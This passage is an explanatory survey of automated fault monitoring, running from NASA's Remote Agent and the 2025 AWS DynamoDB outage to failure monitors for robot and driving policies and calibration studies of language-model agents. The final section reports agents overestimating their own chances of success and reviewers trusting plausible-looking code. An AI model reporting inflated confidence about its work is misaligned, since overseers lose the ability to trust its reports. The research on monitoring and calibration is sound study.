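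This monitor can detect a problem without a description of a leak, whereas CUSUM needs a description of the fault it is looking for. The monitor needs fault descriptions only to identify the problem. But it needs an accurate model of the healthy system. If someone moved a valve and the model still had the old setting, the monitor would report a fault in a healthy aircraft. The same kind of error disrupted the state estimator on the day of the 2003 blackout.

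### Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe it had launched seven months earlier to try out new technology. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, describes the program's three main parts. A planner turned goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, into a schedule. An executive carried out the schedule by sending commands. A diagnosis program called Livingstone worked out whether the hardware had responded as it should.

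Livingstone had a model of 57 components, including 12 power switches and eight thruster valves. The model listed the modes each component could be in. A switch could be on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off or "unknown". After each command, Livingstone predicted the sensor readings. If the real readings contradicted the prediction, it searched for the most likely combination of modes that would explain them.

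The 12 switches alone have nearly 14 billion combinations of modes, too many to try one by one, so Livingstone began with the most likely ones. It used each contradiction to rule out many other combinations at once.

Suppose the executive sends a command to turn off the camera, but a sensor still shows the switch as on. Either the switch is stuck or the sensor is wrong. If a second sensor shows current still flowing to the camera, the readings could come from one stuck switch or two faulty sensors. If each part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing independently, the stuck switch is about a thousand times more likely. If no current is flowing, a single faulty position sensor explains both readings.

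The model used broad categories instead of exact numbers, so separate programs converted each measurement into a category such as "high", "low" or "nominal" before Livingstone received it. The categories let engineers write the model before they knew the hardware in detail, and they had to change little in it later. But a slowly rising reading stays "nominal" until it crosses into the next category, so Livingstone would have missed a slowly turning control wheel unless someone had written a program to look for the trend.

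The "unknown" mode partly addresses Norman's worry about the next, slightly different anomaly. If none of the listed modes matched the readings, Livingstone could still diagnose a component as having failed in an unforeseen way. It couldn't predict what that component would do next, so at most it could find a way to manage without it.

Livingstone used the same model to look for the simplest repair, such as repeating a command or resetting a device. A repair could have side effects. On Deep Space 1, resetting the electronics that steered the engine nozzle also interrupted control of the solar panels. If no repair worked, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan, which took the planner 50 to 90 minutes to produce. If the problem was too serious for replanning, the software stopped trying to recover and waited for help from Earth, according to JPL's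 *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*. A probe cruising through space can usually wait safely, unlike an aircraft or a car.

The engineers couldn't count on a real failure during the few days of the experiment, so they simulated four by feeding Remote Agent false readings:

| Simulated fault | What Remote Agent did |
| --- | --- |
| Camera switch stuck on | Tried repeatedly to turn it off, then made a new plan with the camera left on |
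| Electronics unit not communicating | Reset the unit |
| Faulty sensor | Identified the sensor, rather than the device it was measuring, as the problem |
| Thruster valve stuck closed | Narrowed the fault down to two valves and changed to a way of steering that worked whichever one was stuck |

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* compares the second and third of the four faults to a car's engine warning light, which can mean a bad engine or a bad sensor. The program responded correctly to all four, but the engineers had chosen faults that their model covered, and the unplanned faults that week were in the software.

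### The fault that was not in the model

Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that on the second day, controllers realised Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when they expected. Two processes in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. This could occur only if the two processes reached a certain step in the wrong order, which had never happened in thousands of trials on the ground.

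Livingstone could not diagnose the deadlock because its model covered the spacecraft's hardware but not the executive. The data reaching Earth showed that Remote Agent was still running and otherwise healthy. People detected the fault because the engine should have stopped and hadn't. They ended the run with about 70% of the experiment's objectives met and found the cause by late afternoon.

The team wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because there was too little time to test it. Instead the team designed a six-hour run overnight to cover the remaining objectives, and the spacecraft carried it out that Friday with the bug still in place. This time a message about the ion engine got lost before it reached Remote Agent, so the program's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched its actual state. The mismatch was harmless, and the experiment met all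 its objectives.

Neither bug endangered the spacecraft, because the ground team or the probe's ordinary fault protection could shut down Remote Agent with a single command. But the bugs show that a general monitor is a large program with faults of its own. Tests on the team's simplest simulators had already found more than 800 bugs in six months. Bernard and colleagues put the total development cost at $8 million and noted that no method yet existed to characterise how Remote Agent would behave in new situations. A later version of Livingstone flew as an experiment on the Earth Observing 1 satellite, according to Fandom.

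### Noticing trouble without understanding it

A much simpler program could have detected the deadlock by checking whether the engine stopped when expected. Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis of the University of Maryland wanted to give all artificial agents expectations of this kind. Their 2005 paper, *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, called brittleness arguably the most important problem in artificial intelligence. A brittle system does its task well but fails completely when conditions change even slightly.

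One of their examples was a driverless vehicle in a race organised by DARPA, the US military research agency. It ran into a fence that its sensors couldn't detect, and kept trying to drive forwards. Checking whether it was moving as expected would have exposed the problem, even though the vehicle couldn't detect the fence itself.

They called their remedy the metacognitive loop, because metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. The loop has three steps:

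1. Note an anomaly, which is any difference between what the system expected and what happened.
2. Assess it by comparing it with a list of known types of anomaly.
3. Guide a response into place. If the anomaly matches no known type, the system can ask for help, try things at random, put the task aside, give up or ignore the problem.

The loop also monitors its own progress. If a response goes on too long without results, the system treats that as a new anomaly and has to try something else.

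Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, tested the idea on a program that learns by trial and error. It moved around a grid of eight squares by eight, with a reward in each of two opposite corners. The program used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of how good each action a is in each square s. After every move it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next square − Q(s, a))

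Here r is the reward the program has just received. The learning rate α was 0.5, so each experience moved the estimate halfway to its new value. The discount γ was 0.9, which made later rewards count for less. The program usually took the action with the highest estimate, but 5% of the time it moved at random to explore.

After 10,000 moves the researchers abruptly changed the rewards. In the most extreme case, the corner worth 10 points and the corner worth −10 swapped values. The learner keeps going to the corner that used to be good, so it soon learns that the reward there has changed. It takes much longer to learn that the other corner is now good, because it has learned to avoid it. Even from the next square, it enters that corner only when it explores and randomly picks the right one of four directions, which happens about once in 80 moves.

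The researchers tried 22 changes of reward and ran each one 20 times. The ordinary learner did worse after larger changes. One version of the metacognitive loop tracked the average reward, the time between rewards and the reward in each square. After its expectations had failed three times, it threw away everything it had learned and started again. Anderson and Perlis report that even this crude version beat the ordinary learner after large changes. A more sophisticated version could also do nothing or explore more for a while. It did best overall, although it underperformed after medium-sized changes.

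Starting again is expensive if nothing has changed. Anderson and colleagues express the trade-off as an inequality. The loop improves performance when

D × V > F × I

where D is the number of real changes it detects, V is the average benefit of responding to one, F is the number of false alarms, and I is the average cost of responding to one of those. The detector in the earlier base-rate example gave about ten false alarms for every true one. With that detector, the loop would help only if a correct response gained more than ten times what a needless one cost. Asking a person for help may pass that test when relearning everything does not.

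The loop can still miss trouble that automation hides, because it monitors results. An autopilot whose only expectation was level wings would have found no anomaly during the fuel leak. It would also have needed an expectation about its own effort, for example that the wheel should stay near the centre in steady flight. A designer has to think of that expectation in advance, so the loop reduces the need to foresee particular faults but still depends on the designer choosing the right things to monitor.

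The Maryland group also built a system that took typed requests about trains. When a user asked it to send "the Metro" to Boston, the original system could only reply that it couldn't process the request. The version with a metacognitive loop replied that it didn't know the word "Metro" and asked what it meant. The system could make this judgement about its own knowledge without any information about the Metro, and a user could act on it at once.

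Brittleness remained a problem after these experiments. *Metacognitive AI* (Wei, Shakarian and colleagues, 2024) listed learning programs that need retraining after slight changes among the field's major failures. More recently, *AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) put a language model in charge of the loop. GPT-5.4 monitored measurements from another model's training and adjusted settings such as the learning rate. It could change each setting only by a limited amount at a time, and a separate program rejected any change outside the permitted range.

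The researchers deliberately gave a small language model too little text, so that it memorised its training stories and got worse at new ones. With the manager, its final error on new stories was 54% lower. A simple rule to stop training once that error stopped falling might have done as well. Their experiment with a simulated robot arm is more persuasive, because it called for opposite corrections. When the arm's training was too cautious, the manager raised its rate of safe successes from 41% to 71%. When the training was too aggressive, the same manager with the same instructions raised the rate from 12% to 76%. Each condition had only three runs, and the researchers created the faults themselves.

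### Amazon's automatic repairs in October 2025

In 2001 IBM proposed a similar loop for computer systems that had become too complicated to manage by hand. It called the idea autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that controls heartbeat without conscious effort. The loop monitors the system, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it. Large cloud services now rely on automation of this kind, and a failure at Amazon shows how it can break down.

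*Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025), by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. DynamoDB is a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet system that turns a name into the numerical addresses of working machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which software updates whenever hardware fails or Amazon adds capacity.

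A program called the Planner monitored the machines and regularly produced a new plan for the records. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies ran independently in separate locations so that one could carry on if another failed. The outage began when two of them got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
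2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main record and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor deleted plans that were much older than its own, including the one that the first had just applied.

This removed every address from the record and left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan. People had to repair the system by hand.

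This fault was visible at once because new connections to DynamoDB began to fail, and Amazon's engineers started investigating immediately. A rule that the record must never be empty would have exposed the contradiction, but detection alone would not have restored the service, because the fault had disabled the component that carried out repairs. Having three Enactors did not help either, because they all relied on the same information about which plan was active.

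The later stages of the outage had other causes (times are Pacific):

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 23:48 | DynamoDB's main record becomes empty |
| 00:38 | Engineers identify DNS as the source of the problem |
| 02:25 | Engineers finish restoring the records, but a backlog overwhelms the system that manages Amazon's servers |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting parts of that system |
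| 05:28 | Customers can start new servers again, though many requests still fail |
| 06:52 | Amazon's monitoring detects a problem with the health checks on its load balancers |
| 09:36 | Engineers turn off the automatic response to failed health checks |
| 14:20 | The outage ends |

After DynamoDB came back, the server-management system tried to reconnect to a huge number of machines at once. The load made the attempts time out, and the system queued them to retry, which kept the load high. Retrying is a good repair for a brief fault in one machine, but here it kept the system from recovering. Amazon had no established procedure for this, so its engineers had to work one out.

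The load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, had the opposite problem of repairing things that weren't broken. Their health checks tested new servers before the network connections to those servers were ready. When the checks failed, the automation took healthy equipment out of service, then brought it back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which led the automation to remove more capacity. The engineers stopped the resulting connection errors by turning off the automatic response.

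AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer could remove when health checks fail. This restricts the system's authority to make repairs, much like the limits on how far the training manager could move a setting. It would reduce the damage from a wrong diagnosis but would not make the diagnosis more accurate. AWS also turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against wrong plans.

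### Which repairs work without people

Automatic repair works best when a part stops responding and the system has a healthy replacement or a safe way to restart it. Remote Agent's reset of the electronics unit was this kind of repair, as is the routine replacement of failed hardware in DNS records. Amazon must make many such repairs successfully, but AWS publishes these summaries only after failures with a broad and significant impact, so they don't show what share of faults its automation handles.

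A component that returns wrong data is harder to deal with than one that returns nothing. During the outage, Amazon's customer-support site switched to another region, as its designers had intended. The site was also designed to bypass a program that looked up account details if that program failed to respond. Instead, the program returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate users for almost three hours. To catch the error, the site would have needed a way to check whether the data was plausible, or a second source to compare it with.

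Systems are least able to recover when the fault is in the repair mechanism itself, as with the deadlock and the deleted plan. A designer can move part of that mechanism outside the system, as NASA did with its shutdown command, but someone still has to restore normal operation afterwards. In both failures, that took people who could examine the software and work out how it had reached a state its designers had not expected.

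Successful repairs can also hide trouble, as the autopilot did. Suppose a service needs ten servers and has three spares, and servers keep failing because the room is overheating. The automation replaces the first three, and customers notice nothing. The fourth failure leaves the service short, and the staff have to find the cause with no spares left. The number of spares used corresponds to the angle of the control wheel. The staff would learn of the problem much earlier if the system reported each replacement and how many spares remained.

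Such reports can use little bandwidth. Remote Agent sent Earth its current diagnosis of every device it monitored, along with the progress of its plans, at an average of 10 bits per second.

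## Robots and vehicles that predict their own failures

Remote Agent could diagnose a stuck switch because engineers had described how each switch on the spacecraft should behave. Nobody writes such a description for a robot that learns from examples how to fold a rope. Its controller, or policy, is a neural network that turns camera images and the arm's position into movements. Engineers usually train it by imitation, which means they record people guiding the robot through the task and adjust the network until its movements match the recorded ones.

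A policy like this can hide trouble even more thoroughly than an autopilot. Its neural network produces a movement from any image, whether the image shows thick fog or comes from its training data. An autopilot that is struggling at least turns the control wheel, but a policy in an unfamiliar situation issues commands that look like any others, so the designer has no obvious equivalent of control effort to display. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that policies may fail without warning in such situations, and tend to carry out erratic movements confidently instead of stopping or asking for help.

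Unfamiliar situations are also where these robots fail most. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies that follow instructions in everyday language succeed up to 80% or 90% of the time on tasks from their training, but only 30% to 60% of the time on new ones. Small mistakes also compound, because a slightly wrong movement puts the arm in a position that the recordings don't include, where the next movement is likely to be worse.

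### Substitutes for control effort

*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers first tried to predict self-driving cars' failures from what the car observed, and later combined camera images with the vehicle's state. Monitors now also use the driving network's own calculations and outputs.

One sign that a robot may fail is the distance between its current input and its training data. This is easy to measure, but a policy can often still perform a familiar task when the input is new, for example when the table is a different colour. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested a detector that measured how far each image was from clusters of familiar ones. When a robot had to push a chair under a table from new starting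 positions, the detector raised an alarm at the start of every run, including the successful ones.

Another signal is disagreement between copies of the policy. In their 2026 work, Römer and colleagues trained two copies on the same data in a different order. The copies tend to agree where the data showed clearly what to do, and to differ where it didn't. Each copy builds a movement by starting from random numbers and pushing them, in ten small steps, towards a finished movement. The monitor compares the two copies' pushes, v1 and v2, at each step:

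disagreement = average over the steps of s/(1 − s) × |v1 − v2|²

Here s is the progress from random numbers (0) to a finished movement (1). The weight s/(1 − s) is 0 at the first step, 1 halfway and 9 at the last, so differences count most when the movement is nearly complete. The formula approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also determines how fast CUSUM can detect a change. On a real robot, running the second copy added 89 milliseconds to each decision, making it about one and a half times as long. But both copies were trained on the same recordings, so they may produce the same wrong movement.

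A monitor can also learn from past failures. Gu and colleagues trained a small second network on the policy's internal activations, the numbers it calculates between image and movement. In one simulated set of tasks, the activations from failing runs clustered in the same region even across different tasks. The second network runs in less than a millisecond, but training it requires letting the robot fail many times, which can be expensive or dangerous with real hardware.

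*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes a given movement. Remote Agent compared its predictions with the sensor readings, whereas Foresight passes the sequence of predictions to a second network trained on runs labelled as successes or failures. The sequence matters because the same image can mean different things depending on when it appears. A cup on a table is normal before the robot grasps it, a sign of failure just after the robot should have lifted it, and correct once the robot has put it down.

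It is unclear how much monitors gain from access to a policy's internal activations. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) trained monitors to recognise when a driving network called VAD was planning badly. One monitor used VAD's internal activations, while the other used only the car's state, the driving command and the planned path. The monitor with internal access scored 0.868 at ranking bad plans as riskier than good ones, and the one without it scored 0.924, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. A monitor that uses only inputs and outputs is also easier to move to a different policy.

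### From camera image to alarm

The method in the 2025 paper by Römer and colleagues, called FIPER, combines unfamiliar inputs with disagreement among possible movements. It needs no examples of failure. In one of its simulated tasks, a robot arm pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colours, and each decision goes as follows:

1. The first part of the policy condenses what the robot observes into 128 numbers.
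2. FIPER feeds these numbers into two further networks. One has random weights that never change. The other has learned to reproduce the first one's output, but only on data from successful runs. The difference between their outputs is the novelty score, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar inputs because the second network has had no practice with them.
3. The policy generates 32 possible sequences of the next eight movements.
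4. For each of the eight movements, FIPER divides space into small cells and counts how many of the 32 proposed positions fall into each. From the shares p it calculates the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, and adds up the eight results to get the uncertainty score.
5. FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent decisions, so that a single odd image has little effect.
6. If both totals exceed their thresholds, FIPER raises an alarm.

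The robot carries out the first four movements of a sequence and then repeats the process.

Entropy works better here than a simple measure of spread, such as standard deviation, because a robot can often do a task in several good ways. If half the proposed positions are 10 centimetres to the left of an obstacle and half are 10 centimetres to the right, the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, but the entropy is only 1 bit because the proposals fall into two cells. If the policy scatters its proposals evenly over eight cells across the same 20 centimetres, the standard deviation drops to about 6 centimetres and the entropy rises to 3 bits. The scattered proposals are worse because some would hit the obstacle, and only the entropy reflects this.

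FIPER requires both scores to be high to raise an alarm, because each is often high in a successful run. At its most sensitive threshold, it caught 91% of failures and gave false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When either score alone could trigger the alarm, it caught nearly all failures but gave false alarms in 95% of successful runs.

### A threshold from 99 successful runs

The designer still has to choose the thresholds. CUSUM needs the probability distribution of healthy readings, which nobody can write down for a robot's novelty score. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, instead sets the threshold directly from examples.

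Suppose the designer wants false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs and has recorded 99 successful runs for calibration, meaning for setting the threshold. The procedure is:

1. Find the highest score in each run.
2. Sort these 99 values from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, rounding up if the result isn't a whole number.
4. Use the 95th smallest value as the threshold.

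This works because nothing distinguishes a new successful run under the same conditions from the 99 calibration runs. If we rank all 100 runs by their highest scores, the new run is equally likely to take any place. Its highest score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5% chance. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, and it covers the whole run because the ranking uses each run's highest score.

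The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the designer might have recorded. With any particular set, the true rate could easily be 3% or 7%. A 5% target requires at least 19 runs. With 10 runs, step 3 gives 11 × 0.95, which rounds up to 11, and there is no eleventh value. FIPER's two tasks on real robots had 10 calibration runs each, enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 10% but not 5%.

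The method's guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor will catch. Even a useless score, unrelated to failure, would satisfy the guarantee.

The argument also depends on the new run resembling the calibration runs. Suppose the highest scores of successful runs follow a bell curve, and the designer sets the threshold for 5% false alarms. If a change in lighting then raises every score by one standard deviation, but the robot still succeeds at its task, the false-alarm rate rises to 26%. If a worn sensor instead lowers the scores by the same amount, the rate falls to 0.4%, but the monitor will probably miss more failures. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) set thresholds this way for a two-armed robot in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. They warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors, a different operator or a changed environment can invalidate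 the guarantee.

This weakness matters because designers want the monitor mainly for unfamiliar conditions. When Gu and colleagues calibrated their monitor on some tasks and tested it on others, it gave more false alarms than the target allowed on three of five sets of tasks. A designer can restore the guarantee by recording successful runs in the new conditions, but only after noticing that the conditions have changed.

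FIPER's results show the same problem, and also what the guarantee costs. The researchers tried three kinds of threshold, with false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%. The constant threshold is the one described above. The band also uses conformal prediction, but varies over the course of a run. The third kind simply compares each score with the usual scores at the same point in a run, and has no guarantee. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm, as a share of the longest time allowed for the task:

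| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, with guarantee | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Band, with guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Moment by moment, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |

Even with the two guaranteed thresholds, the false-alarm rate was more than twice the average target, mainly because many test runs took place in unfamiliar conditions. These thresholds also gave later alarms. Römer and colleagues concluded that the thresholds were better suited to detecting failures than predicting them.

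### Recognising a failure or predicting it

Römer's team tested FIPER on 1,540 runs of five tasks. They provoked failures by changing the size of the blocks, for example, or by twisting the rope so that it bent differently. With the moment-by-moment threshold, the results were:

| Task | Test runs | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 32% |
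| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 27% |

The two real tasks look best, but with 20 runs each they are weak evidence.

The time of the alarm is measured from the start of the task, so it doesn't show how long before the failure the alarm came. A robot that drops a block early on may keep trying to grasp it until time runs out. An alarm 30% of the way through would then still count as early, even though it may have come after the mistake that made the run fail.

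A monitor can also score well just by detecting that a run is taking too long. In one simulator that Gu and colleagues used, a run ended as soon as the robot succeeded, so every failed run lasted the maximum time. Run length alone would have separated the failures from the successes perfectly. To prevent this, they compared runs of the same task only up to the length of the shortest one.

FIPER's developers introduced a score that gives more credit for catching a failure sooner. By this measure, FIPER is a modest improvement on a monitor that provides no information. FIPER scored 0.65 and the best of its rivals scored 0.60, while an alarm that sounded at the start of every run would score 0.50, because it would catch every failure immediately but wrongly flag every successful run.

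Gu's team came closer to measuring lead time by asking people to watch recordings of failed runs and mark when they would have taken over. In simulation, the monitor often raised its alarm earlier than that. On one set of tasks, it flagged 40% of the failures after the robot's first step. Little could have gone wrong by then, so the monitor must have relied mostly on the starting scene and the instruction. This is real prediction, and in principle an operator could use it to decide not to start the task.

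The monitor did less well on a real robot arm. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot. On the tasks used for training, the monitor had an 87% chance of ranking a failed run as riskier than a successful one. On new tasks the chance was 64%. In the two failures they describe from these runs, the alarm came too late to be a prediction, once after the robot had frozen and once after an object had slipped out of its gripper.

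Recognising a failure can still be useful, because a robot that drops a cup but carries on as if it were holding it can waste several minutes or do damage. On the longest tasks in the Foresight experiments, simulated household jobs averaging more than 8,500 steps, Foresight's balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 64% for the best earlier method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported each method at whichever false-alarm target gave it the best result. They also do not measure how much warning the robot's operators would have had.

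A monitor trained on one policy may also misjudge another. Zhang and colleagues trained Foresight on a policy called π0.5 and used it to monitor a simpler one, ACT. Foresight had a 94% chance of ranking a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one. When it was trained on ACT and used to monitor π0.5, the chance was 56%, barely better than guessing. They think this is probably because π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes. If it misses a toy lion it should pick up first, it may pick up a banana and then go back for the lion. ACT seldom recovers, so a monitor that has only seen ACT may treat the missed lion as a failure. An engineer who improves a robot's policy may therefore make its monitor less accurate.

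The monitor that compares two copies of a policy was better at ignoring harmless changes. Römer and colleagues tested it with unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background, and in simulation with changed camera angles and layouts. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Its balanced accuracy was 72%, which implies that it caught about 63% of the failures. Using four copies instead of two raised accuracy on the real robot from 73% to 78%, but each decision took about two and a half times as long as with no monitor.

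### Less than two seconds on the road

In their driving experiments, Liang and colleagues did measure lead time. They ran three driving networks on 220 simulated routes and recorded collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. Their monitor reads the networks' internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the road. It gives each item a risk score ℓ and combines the N scores with a formula that prevents one dangerous item from disappearing in the average:

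risk = ln( (1/N) × Σ e^ℓ )

If one pedestrian scores 8 and 99 other items score 0, the ordinary average is 0.08, but this formula gives 3.4.

The researchers trained the monitor on 132 routes, used 44 to adjust it and tested it on another 44. They counted an alert as correct only if it came in the two seconds before a failure. On one of the networks, DriveTransformer, the monitor caught about half the failures, with an average warning of about 1.4 seconds. Counting missed failures as zero, the average was 0.70 seconds. A simpler monitor, which checked whether the car's recent plans were consistent, caught slightly more failures but gave a little less warning.

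Drivers need about 2.7 seconds on average to begin taking over, so a 1.4-second warning is of little use to them, but it could help an automatic brake. With that warning, the brakes from the earlier backup-controller example would slow a car from 20 metres per second to about 6 before it hit a stationary obstacle.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. The researchers allowed the monitor to sound wrongly in up to 5% of the moments when no failure was near, or up to three seconds in every minute of such driving. They also chose the threshold using the test routes, so a threshold fixed in advance might do worse. Advani's result raises doubts about why the monitor beat the others. The monitor had learned from past failures, while the others were hand-designed scores based on the car's plans and surroundings. A monitor that learned from failures without access to the network's internal representations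 might have done as well.

### After the alarm

Researchers often suggest that a robot could stop, go back a step or ask a person for help when the alarm sounds. Gu's team let every trial run to the end, so their results don't show whether any of these responses would have helped.

Suppose a robot fails in 10 of every 100 runs and calls a person whenever FIPER predicts a failure. At the average error rates above, the moment-by-moment threshold would lead to about 41 calls, 9 of them for real failures. The guaranteed band would lead to about 22 calls, 7 of them for real failures. Römer and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the job. In surgery, an early warning may justify many false alarms. In a warehouse, a misplaced object often does little harm, while a person has to check every false alarm.

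A team can also use the warnings to improve the policy instead of rescuing the current run. In the 2026 experiments by Römer and colleagues, people recorded new demonstrations mainly for the tasks and starting scenes on which the two copies of the policy disagreed most. After 150 new demonstrations, the robot succeeded in an average of 47% of attempts across three real tasks, compared with 39% for the best alternative way of choosing what to demonstrate.

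The clearest evidence that an alarm can improve the outcome comes from simulated driving. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates whether a car's planned path will lead to a collision. It uses the driving network's internal representations and compares the planned path with the predicted paths of other road users. When the estimated risk is high, the car brakes to a stop.

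The monitor's tests used a simulator that stages dangerous encounters with obstacles that are stationary, approaching from the side or coming head-on. A driving network called UniAD crashed in 63.9% of the encounters without the monitor and 23.7% with the monitor and automatic braking. A second version of the monitor, which used only the internal representations, reduced crashes to 26.5%. Some crashes would probably have remained even with perfect alarms, since an oncoming vehicle can still hit a stopped car.

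The test favoured braking because every encounter was dangerous. In the simulator, about half of the plans the monitor examined led to a collision. At a threshold that caught half of those collisions, 95% of its alarms were correct. If it made errors at the same rates in traffic where one plan in 1,000 led to a collision, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

Xiong's team also ran the monitor on recordings of real drives, using four driving networks. When it caught half of the plans that would have led to a collision, between 37% and 54% of its alarms were false. A car that braked to a standstill at every alarm would make many needless stops, and an unexpected stop in traffic can itself cause a collision.

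## Language-model agents that report on their own work

A driving monitor like the one Xiong's team built outputs only a risk score. A language model can put a similar judgement into a sentence, such as "I keep having to correct this, and I don't know why." Norman imagined a first officer making that kind of remark, which the autopilots he wrote about could not make.

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a command, known as a tool call, that might edit a file or query a database. Other software carries out the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. The model can add a remark about its progress at any point in the loop with almost no extra computation.

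But language models learn to write from human text, so an agent's remark can sound right even if it has nothing to do with how the task is going. To replace the first officer, an agent has to report trouble truthfully, without being asked, and before the harm occurs.

### Predicting success before starting

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent states 80% confidence on each of 100 tasks and completes 55 of them, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. An agent that stated 55% on every task would have no gap, but nobody could use its forecasts to decide which tasks to give to a person. Researchers therefore also measure ranking, which is how reliably completed tasks got higher forecasts than failed ones. Guessing again scores 0.5.

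*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected estimates of an agent's chance of success before and after it attempted each of 100 programming tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires changing an average of 107 lines across about four files per task. Before the agent began, another copy of the same model read the task and the existing code, without running anything, and estimated the chance of success. After the agent finished, a third copy reviewed the result and gave its own estimate.

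| Model | Tasks completed | Average estimate after review | Ranking before the work | Ranking after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI) | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates made before the work were overconfident too. Gemini's averaged 99%, which leaves almost no room to mark a task as difficult. The early estimates still ranked the tasks slightly better than the later reviews did, although the reviewers could see the finished code. With only 100 tasks, this difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The early estimate was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of an option it needed. The reviewer saw tidy code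 and raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

Overconfidence varies a lot between models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate, from the description alone, their chance of completing command-line tasks. On two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 and 15 points, while a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, was overconfident by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their estimates on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

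A model's performance is harder to predict on tasks that combine several skills. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested the self-knowledge of 16 models from eight developers. In one experiment, the models predicted how they would do on 112 tasks that each combined two of eight subjects. Every model's average forecast was above 73%, but none got more than 54% of the tasks right. This matters for agents because nearly all their work combines skills. An agent that is good at reading instructions and writing database queries may still be bad at working out which database the instructions refer to.

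The successors to these models can look better calibrated because they complete more tasks, even if they judge their own work no better. If Gemini still gave estimates of 77% but completed 77% of the tasks instead of 22%, its gap would disappear, even if its estimates still didn't help distinguish the tasks it would complete from those it would fail. The newest models do complete far more. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluation organisation METR reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 solves a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks that represent about a month of academic work. The same review quotes Anthropic's finding, from an exercise with biology experts, that the model is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. A judgement about novelty has no quick check comparable to the tests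 that can expose a wrong estimate about code.

### Noticing trouble partway through

A forecast made at the start corresponds to a pilot's opinion of the weather before take-off. Norman's first officer noticed a change during the flight. Kaddour and colleagues looked for something similar by having a copy of the model read the agent's work so far, at three points in each run, and estimate its chance of success:

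| Share of the run completed | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Tasks actually completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |

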